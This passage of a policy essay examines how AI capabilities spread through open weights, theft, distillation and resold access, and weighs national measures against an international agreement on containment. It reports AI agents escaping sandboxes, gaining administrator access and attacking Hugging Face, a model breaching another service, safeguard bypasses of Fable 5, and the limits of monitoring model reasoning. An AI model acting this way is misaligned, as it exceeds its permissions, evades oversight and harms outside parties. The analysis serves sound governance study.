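| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | – |
| CAISI | July 2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | – | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | – | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | about 3 months | – |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag had fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag grew slightly over roughly the same period. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Some developers may tune their models to the public tests, in which case the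 shorter estimates understate the lag.

In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, people could download GLM-5.3, a model with comparable skill. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The head start helped defenders, but a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations take longer than five months to update their systems.

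The same arithmetic gives rough dates for later models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can take over AISI's hardest simulated company network. An open model would match it in December if the lag is three months, or in March or April 2027 if the lag is six or seven. This is only a rule of thumb, because a lag in average scores is a poor guide to when one particular ability will appear. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. Developers usually have a model in-house before they release it, so they could warn the makers of vulnerable software earlier than these dates suggest.

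### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gets the current version, possibly before its release and without the filters around it. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Hackers can break in from outside, an employee can carry the file out, or someone can tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre. The developer can defend against all of these, with help from its government, but it can't get the weights back once they are stolen.

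The usual yardstick for such defences comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels. Each level names the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not after this target in particular.
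- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the routine operations of the most capable states' hacking agencies.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those same agencies.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* puts both below it. Anthropic objects to how the reviewers assessed it. Two unnamed people are weak evidence, and the difference between "at" and "below" level 3 determines whether a criminal gang could steal a model or only a state could. But in both accounts, neither company could reliably keep out a determined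 government. This is believable because OpenAI's own agents got administrator access to one of its research clusters in July. Moving up a level could also be expensive for the companies, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes.

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, but a successful spy would keep quiet and the victim might never find out. The best-known leak of weights against a developer's wishes happened in early 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted it on a public forum within about a week. Meta demanded that websites remove their copies, but others kept circulating.

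A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it to itself, unlike whoever posted LLaMA, because sharing it would give up the advantage over rivals that the state stole it to gain. Theft therefore gives fewer people access to a model than publication does, but the model is more capable and its new owner has a great deal of compute.

### Distillation

Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model without the weights leaving the original developer's computers. A company opens accounts with the provider of a stronger model, sends the model large numbers of carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model on the answers, including the reasoning if it can get it. The company's model improves at the kinds of task the questions covered, but it learns the stronger model's refusals only if the company includes them in the training data.

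A provider can make it harder for others to train a copy of its model on the model's answers. It can look for accounts whose questions resemble training material, limit how much each customer may ask, and hide the model's reasoning. But it has to do this without driving off honest customers, who may also send millions of requests, and it can't take back answers it has already sent.

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI took up the subject. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After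 two months of silence from Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), lists their intervention along with new complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI's first public report on its measures against distillation. The commentary treats the accusation as an attack from the moral high ground.

Moonshot's own reply is more technical. According to 佘, the company said that the leap in its Kimi K3 model came mainly from original changes to the architecture, not from copying existing models. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after Anthropic had strengthened its defences, which should have been impossible if Chinese models depended wholly on distillation. This is good evidence against total dependence, but Moonshot could still have used some distillation. A company can design a new architecture and also train it on answers from another company's model, some of which it may have collected before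 the defences improved.

Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also supported Moonshot, writing that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. OpenAI would have gained from the opposite conclusion. Distillation is probably one reason the lag is short, but not the main one. If so, ending distillation would give defenders more time, but it would not stop capable models from appearing in other countries.

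### Hosted access under false names

People abroad can also use a model that its developer never meant to offer them. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't sell Claude in China. Resellers get around such limits by opening accounts under false names or through companies in permitted countries, and pass their customers' requests along. To the provider, the traffic looks like it comes from an ordinary business. In its February allegations, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillers harder to spot.

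Access through resold or disguised accounts is the easiest kind of leakage to reverse, because the user loses the whole model as soon as the provider closes the account. Until then, the provider's filters still apply, and it keeps a record of what the user asked. But closing accounts one at a time is slow when a network can open thousands, and the provider first has to recognise the disguised ones. The provider's own government can require it to check customers' identities, but a foreign government can do little except prosecute resellers on its territory, if it wants to.

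### What open weights are good for

One argument for open models is that they give users more control. A hospital or government office that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. AISI also considers open models more stable than hosted ones, because no provider can change or retire the copy an organisation relies on. This control also matters politically to a country without frontier developers of its own. If its ministries depend on a hosted American model, a company or the US government could cut off their access, which neither could do if the ministries already had an open model on their own servers.

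Open models are also cheaper, as AISI's figures show, which limits what closed providers can charge and gives them a commercial motive to warn against open models. Lawfare reports a claim by someone close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The motive doesn't make the companies' warnings false, but it is a good reason to prefer evidence from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI, which have no competing model to sell. Those three largely agree with Anthropic on the main facts about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

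Researchers need weights too, because some safety research requires looking inside a model, which outsiders can't do through a chat window. A model's faults are also more likely to be found when more people examine it. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay in defence of open models, argues that openness ultimately makes the technology safer. Its best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, in which closed models refused to help the victim and an open model helped.

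That case is a problem for proposals to restrict only the most capable open models. Such a restriction would preserve most of the benefits of openness, because a hospital that summarises patients' notes doesn't need a model that can write exploits, but Hugging Face needed one that was good at security work. Closed providers could meet that need by approving defenders in advance and lifting the filters for them, as Anthropic did for the organisations it chose in April. But Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it was attacked, and a small company in a country that American providers don't serve might never get one.

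### How much harm the spread has done so far

Sceptics can point out that capable open models have been available for some time without a disaster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks in July 2026. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on 20 tasks on average. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than Kimi K3, but still limited. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a concern because anyone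 can run it as an agent.

Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does slightly, but a month is a short time to plan a serious attack, carry it out and have it traced. Attribution is also difficult, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

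Seven weeks later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

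The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3's weights were released, but this timing does not establish that the release caused it, because several stronger closed models also appeared in September and some of the attackers were using resold access. The centre's findings indicate that the spread of models has done some harm. They give little support to the idea that leaked models have so far enabled attacks that were impossible before, which the more alarming forecasts depend on. Neither a ban on publishing weights nor stricter checks on customers would have stopped all the attackers, since some bought resold access and others had already downloaded a model.

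## Why containment may depend on every country

The third premise of the argument for an agreement is that no country can contain rogue agents and leaked models alone. The fact that they cross borders doesn't establish this, because a country might be able to defend itself against threats from abroad without other governments' help. In its strongest form, the case for the premise is that an agent can escape from any country where someone builds capable AI, and anyone who publishes a dangerous model's weights makes them available everywhere. The agent or model can then keep running in any country where nobody stops it. So a government that made its own developers perfectly safe would still face the consequences of mistakes made elsewhere. If that is right, containment is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the country that does least.

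*International Governance*, a textbook chapter, argues that countries can't regulate AI effectively just within their own borders, because no country has a monopoly on AI development, the harms are global, and governments fear that strict rules would leave them behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives similar reasons. But the fear of being left behind explains only why a government might not want to regulate, and the premise is about what governments can do.

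### Who gains from speed and who bears the harm

An external cost is one that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Suppose a state can gain $10 billion by letting its AI developer skip six months of safety work, and the shortcut causes an expected $30 billion of harm. If a fifth of the harm falls at home, the state gains $10 billion and loses $6 billion, so it goes ahead. The world as a whole loses $20 billion, even though nobody has acted maliciously or irrationally.

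*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits, so it tends to do too little. Within a country, the government can correct this with fines, liability or regulation. Countries face the same problem, but the economist Scott Barrett points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that there is no world government to correct it. An arrangement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each state must find it worth keeping.

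This argument is stronger when more of the harm falls abroad. In the Medicare breach, an American company wanted the research and Australian agencies had to deal with the intrusion. But if half the harm in the example fell at home, the state would lose 15 to gain 10, and it would hold back even without a treaty. A botnet that took over the internet would do enormous damage in the United States, wherever it came from. So a large state already has a strong selfish reason to be careful about the worst disasters, if it believes they could happen.

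### Three kinds of public good

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Protection from a runaway agent would be one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of what people contribute. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorted the public goods that states provide into three kinds:

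- **Aggregate effort:** the total matters. Slowing climate change is an example, and Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, notes that it could succeed without Monaco or Montenegro.
- **Single best effort:** only the best contribution matters. If one country builds a system that can deflect an asteroid, it protects everybody.
- **Weakest link:** the smallest contribution sets the level for all. Polio survives if a single country fails to eliminate it.

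*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, an island that needs dykes against flooding. The lowest dyke determines how safe everyone is.

Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributions come closest to the ideal when the result depends on the weakest effort, fall further short when it depends on the total, and fall furthest short when it depends only on the best effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. This is because a family on the island that neglects its dyke floods its own house along with its neighbours', so it can't rely on their work. When one good effort is enough for everybody, each family can hope that another will make it.

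If containment resembles the island, states may need little more than reassurance that the others are doing their part, which weakens the case for a strict treaty. But unlike the islanders, who all want to stay dry and gain nothing from a low dyke, a state with a careless developer gains speed in AI development. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, shows another way reassurance can fail. The last country with a disease could end it for the whole world, but it counts only the benefit to itself, which is small because vaccination in other countries already gives it some protection. He concludes that eradication can require strong international institutions even when the benefits to the world exceed the costs.

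### Five states and one careless one

A small calculation, using invented figures because nobody knows the real ones, shows how much a single weak state can matter. Suppose that five states have developers whose agents could escape, and that four of those states each have a 0.99 chance of getting through a year without an escape. If the states' failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid an escape is the product of their separate chances.

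| The five states | Chance of a year with no escape |
|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Four at 0.99, one at 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The same, but one strong state improves to 0.999 | 0.78 |
| The same, but the weak state improves to 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Four perfect states, one at 0.80 | 0.80 |

Improving the strong state to 0.999 cuts its own risk by nine tenths but makes the world barely safer. Halving the weak state's risk helps far more. Without that improvement, the yearly chance of avoiding an escape couldn't rise above 0.80, even if the other four states never failed. The gap between careful and careless containment also widens over time. If the yearly figures stayed the same, the chance of ten years without an escape would be about 61% with five careful states and 7% if one of the five were careless.

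Every state's figure affects the result, so this isn't a pure weakest-link problem. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses the term "weaker-link" goods for cases like this, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count. It finds that states can design self-enforcing arrangements for such goods that leave everyone better off. The strong states' improvements do so little here mainly because those states have so little risk left to remove. If the weak state's last improvements were extremely expensive, spending the money elsewhere could still be sensible.

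The assumption that states fail independently is doubtful, because developers use the same software and copy one another's methods, but dropping it hardly changes the total in the second row. The chance of a year without an escape would be 0.80 if the strong states failed only in years when the weak state also failed, and 0.76 if no two states ever failed in the same year. Shared flaws matter more for what happens after an escape, because defenders might have to deal with several agents at once. Competition with the weak state could also lead the other four to cut corners. If that lowered each one's chance of a year without an escape from 0.99 to 0.95, the total would fall to 0.65.

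### An agent that copies itself

The five-state example is about preventing escapes. Ending one is more like controlling a disease. In Barrett's model, a disease dies out where each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. An untreated case of polio leads to about six more in a population without immunity, so a country has to immunise about five sixths of its people to stop it spreading. The disease disappears from the world only if every country reaches that level. Until then, it can return to a country that had eliminated it, as smallpox did when it spread from South Africa to Botswana.

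No agent is known to have copied itself and survived in this way, so the following rates are also invented. Suppose each copy of an agent makes 0.3 new copies a week on average. Defenders in country A find and remove half of the copies there each week, and defenders in country B remove a fifth. If each country starts with 100 copies, A has 80 after a week and B has 110. The number of copies in A halves about every three weeks until the agent dies out. In B it doubles about every seven weeks and reaches roughly 14,000 after a year if nothing changes.

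Now suppose that for every hundred copies in B, one new copy also appears in A each week. A still removes copies faster than they multiply on its territory, but it never gets rid of them all. It ends up with about one copy for every thirty in B, and its numbers grow as fast as B's. If A removed 80% a week instead of 50%, it would halve that to one for every sixty. Because the numbers double every seven weeks, this would only delay the growth in A by seven weeks. If B instead raised its removal rate from 20% to 35%, a smaller improvement, the agent would slowly die out in both countries.

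This is the best argument for premise 3, but it depends on several simplifications. It assumes that copies mostly stay where they are. Barrett notes that if people mixed evenly across the world, the global average would matter instead of the worst country. In the example, the average removal rate is 35%, which is just enough. But copies probably wouldn't stay evenly spread, because they would last longest where removal is slowest. The example also treats removal as a purely national effort, although a large cloud company can delete hijacked accounts in its data centres abroad. And removal would surely speed up in both countries once the agent caused real damage.

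### How Bengio and Rogoff make the case

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told members of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that they faced a threat "none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). As evidence, he said that agents had escaped and launched coordinated attacks, and that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solution. He asked for a collective agreement that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and for a shared mechanism for reporting incidents.

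The evidence supports Bengio's claim that the danger is real better than it supports the word "none". The United States could have regulated all the companies involved, so his argument also depends on his description of AI development as a race that threatens every nation. A country couldn't make itself safe by slowing down if its rivals carried on.

He had put this more modestly in February. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him as saying, as a researcher and not as the report's chair, that an international agreement is in the "rational interest of various countries" because each side wants the other to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear risks. Just Security later paraphrased this as the rational interest of every country. The change matters because an agreement among "various" countries could include only the United States and China, while one among "every" country would need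 nearly 200 signatures.

Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, starts from the rivalry between the United States and China. In *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, he compares the attack on Hugging Face to the unproven theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, since human error and hubris would be to blame in both cases. American companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. Rogoff replies that if China can imitate or steal every major breakthrough, a permanent race gives neither country a lasting lead and leaves both with more dangerous systems. He writes that winning will matter little if the race creates "hazards that no country can contain".

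Rogoff makes a conditional claim about the future and doesn't try to show that such hazards exist already. His point about China is partly right. American leads have been short, but even a few months can give defenders time to repair their software. His argument gives the United States a reason to negotiate with China, but he says little about why Brazil or Kenya would have to join.

### How many countries count

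Very few countries can build a frontier model, and Blomquist and colleagues accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, explains why the number of countries able to build one is likely to stay small for now. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines for producing them, and one in the United States dominates their design. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, and uses this supply chain as evidence that governments could enforce one.

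Having fewer states doesn't by itself make the world safe. If there are only two, and their chances of going a year without an escape are 0.99 and 0.80, the chance that neither has one is 0.79, hardly better than with five states. But an agreement would be much easier to negotiate, because two governments could remove nearly all the risk. With so few states, a treaty may even be unnecessary for some purposes. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states that have enough resources, and enough at stake, to provide a public good whatever the others do. They warn that such states could also make the race worse by acting separately.

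Miotti expects the number of countries that matter to grow. He thinks better algorithms and more efficient chips could, within a few years, reduce the resources needed for superintelligence until nobody can monitor them, and that smaller groups might eventually build it. He doesn't give a probability for this. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal, allows a core group of states to adopt its rules first but calls for them to apply to every country eventually.

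Running a model takes far fewer resources than building one, so containing an agent or model that is out of its developer's control depends on more countries than preventing one from being built. The largest models can run only in countries with suitable data centres, but smaller open models run on ordinary computers, so containing them depends on every country.

### Which risks fit the weakest-link description

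The argument that containment may depend on every country best fits an engineered disease. If an open model helped someone make one, the disease would spread beyond its first victims, and *The Corona-Pandemic* points out that a COVID-19 outbreak anywhere put every other country at risk. A weak link could be the country that published the model, the one where somebody misused it, or any country that failed to stop the outbreak. The argument would fit almost as well for an AI agent that copied itself faster than some countries removed it.

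Preventing AI from escaping frontier laboratories also depends on the country with the weakest safeguards, but for now only two or three countries have such laboratories. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger, so it is an exaggeration to say that containment depends on every country in this case.

Preventing the publication of dangerous weights fits the idea of a global public good in one respect, since a single publisher can undo everyone else's restraint. A rule that bound China's companies but not Amazon, for instance, would delay the spread by about three months without preventing it. But Anomaly argues that the idea works only for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, and he criticises Barrett for stretching it to bans on cloning. By that standard it fits badly, because a country that relies on free Chinese models wouldn't regard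 a halt to their publication as a benefit, although nearly everyone would be glad to see a runaway agent stopped.

The argument that containment depends on every country fits ordinary hacking with a leaked model poorly. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is safer whichever country the attacker works from. Defence of this kind is closer to an aggregate effort, because each repaired computer leaves attackers with one fewer to hijack and no single country's neglect cancels the work done elsewhere.

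Inventing a way to keep agents under control would depend on the single best effort, since one laboratory's discovery could serve everyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors have an interest in sharing certain safety research. But Hirshleifer's result suggests that countries will spend too little on it, because each can wait for another to pay. Rivals may also keep their findings secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reasons for this, including that safety work can make AI more capable, help a rival's strategic programmes or expose sensitive technology. Even if one country discovers how to stop agents from escaping, the method would protect the world only if every country with a developer capable of building such agents applied it.

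## What one country can do alone

A government that fears rogue agents and leaked models can act alone. It can regulate its own developers, restrict foreign access to their models, keep advanced chips from its rivals, use a technical lead to strengthen defences, and threaten to sabotage a foreign project that it considers too dangerous. People who prefer these measures to a treaty have to show only that the remaining danger is tolerable, or that a treaty would do little to reduce it.

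The first arguments for acting alone are strong. The developers of the most capable models are American, so one government can regulate them. National measures can also be fast. In June 2026 the US government got two models switched off worldwide within hours, while arms treaties usually take years to negotiate. If a national rule turns out badly, the government can change it without other countries' agreement. Acting alone also avoids the worst outcome of a treaty, in which one country slows down as promised while the other secretly carries on and ends up in the lead.

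### Controls at the source

The simplest national measure is to make developers run their tests properly. *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, a Bloomberg editorial published by Advisor Perspectives, treats the summer's incidents as human failures. OpenAI had failed to constrain behaviour that it had prompted. Meta had accidentally given a model internet access before the model breached another company's service. The editors want Congress to consider three measures that require no diplomacy: confidential reporting of serious incidents, outside audits of laboratories that test models with advanced offensive abilities, and clearer liability for harm to outsiders.

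Much of the evidence supports them, including OpenAI's finding that its agents attacked infrastructure far less often in the setup used for the public ChatGPT. But a problem can recur even if it is fixable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. This was two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, when its engineers had every reason to isolate its models properly.

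OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for holes in the containment. It has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but the system depends on monitoring to tell people when to give that order. In July nobody gave one for about eight days after the break-in began, and the agent in the Medicare case had finished long before anyone knew it needed to be stopped.

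Good monitoring takes a lot of compute and is imperfect. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A company that uses that much compute for monitoring is at a disadvantage against a less careful competitor. A national law can remove the disadvantage among companies at home by requiring all of them to monitor, but it does nothing about competitors abroad, who may gain from the law.

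Without a law, each company decides when to pause development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced its first safety pause in August, partly because it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its own policy committed it to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI was already rewriting the policy, and that Anthropic thought its safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary. Even when a company has good reasons to change its policy, a commitment it can rewrite is weaker than a law.

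Anthropic later slowed down too, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. In response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, as does work at other companies. A company that pauses alone may have time to repair its own sandboxes, but on this estimate its pause gives the world almost no extra time.

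Existing laws already address some of these risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European Union law. The procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight. Internal models deserve more attention than this, since most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, which could help, but the promise is voluntary.

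Domestic rules are the best of the five instruments against rogue agents, and they could prevent incidents like those of 2026. They can also limit leakage by requiring a country's developers to guard their model weights better and forbidding them to publish dangerous ones. A government can set conditions for foreign companies that sell in its market, but it can't send an auditor into a laboratory in another country or order that laboratory to halt a training run.

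### Export controls on models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees.

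Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, it announced that it was switching off both models for everyone, so a rule against foreigners also cut off Americans.

The government could act so quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

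The directive followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit.

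Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back. The government may also have worried less about these particular flaws than about what the next bypass would reveal, and Anthropic admits that no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses. But if the tests were right, the directive denied people an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, considers this the reason the restriction was so hard to sustain.

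On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses. So the directive produced better safeguards, but it also caused an 18-day shutdown. Congress could probably get the same results with a law requiring testing before release.

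### Whether hosted access is an export

The legal basis of the directive is doubtful because the weights of a hosted model stay in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that users abroad get access to the model's capability without possessing the technology. But American law counts some transactions inside the country as exports. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, for example, makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The dispute is therefore about whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing its technology.

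Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, because a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

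Commerce's best reply would be that access still gives away part of the technology, through distillation. The Harvard essay answers that a skilled programmer can slowly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. This analogy is a good argument about what the regulations mean, but a less convincing one about what they should cover, because distillation may be much easier to do at scale.

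No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the bill, so the legal objection is a poor reason to dismiss export controls on hosted models altogether.

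American law cannot control weights that a foreign company has already published, which makes them a harder limit on what the United States can do alone. A licence requirement works when someone within the government's reach holds the item and can refuse to hand it over. Nobody in the United States had that power over GLM-5.3, and the model cannot be recalled now that it is public. Washington could forbid Americans to use it, but criminals would be unlikely to comply, so the ban would mainly affect law-abiding users.

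The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for open source as well as security and control, and thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance them. The US government can only try to influence that decision.

Export controls on models limit one kind of leakage, the use of hosted models by people abroad, and can make distillation harder. They do almost nothing about rogue agents, because they restrict who can use a model, and no customer had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

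### Export controls on chips

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks from open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a developer's supply of them limits how many experiments it can run, how large a model it can train and how many copies it can serve. Unlike model weights, chips are also physical objects that only a few companies can make.

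The controls have had a visible effect. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia, the American market leader. Huawei's chips are slower and it makes fewer of them, so its total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a good deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips worldwide because Chinese customers already want more than it can supply.

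Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

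A shortage of buildings or electricity doesn't explain the gap. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of all Chinese data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, over two-fifths of the American 56. Those figures include data centres that do no AI work, but they fit the view that China's bottleneck is chips.

Chinese models are surprisingly only months behind, given how little domestic compute China has. Clever engineering is probably part of the explanation, and comparing one large site with another exaggerates the gap between whole countries. Chinese developers have also used American computing power. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists chips smuggled into China, chips rented in data centres just outside it, and the outputs of American models. Parekh is a commentator, not an investigator, but PBS News reported that Nvidia's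 chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Chinese companies used to be able to get around the rules without smuggling by renting chips abroad, for example in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies. According to BIS (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

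According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the official scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because somebody might divert them.

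In the same rule, BIS abolished the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced. Chip policy has changed direction too. Earlier, in January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China by agreeing to consider applications case by case. The controls can slow a rival only as long as successive administrations keep them in place, and each has reasons to use them in bargaining.

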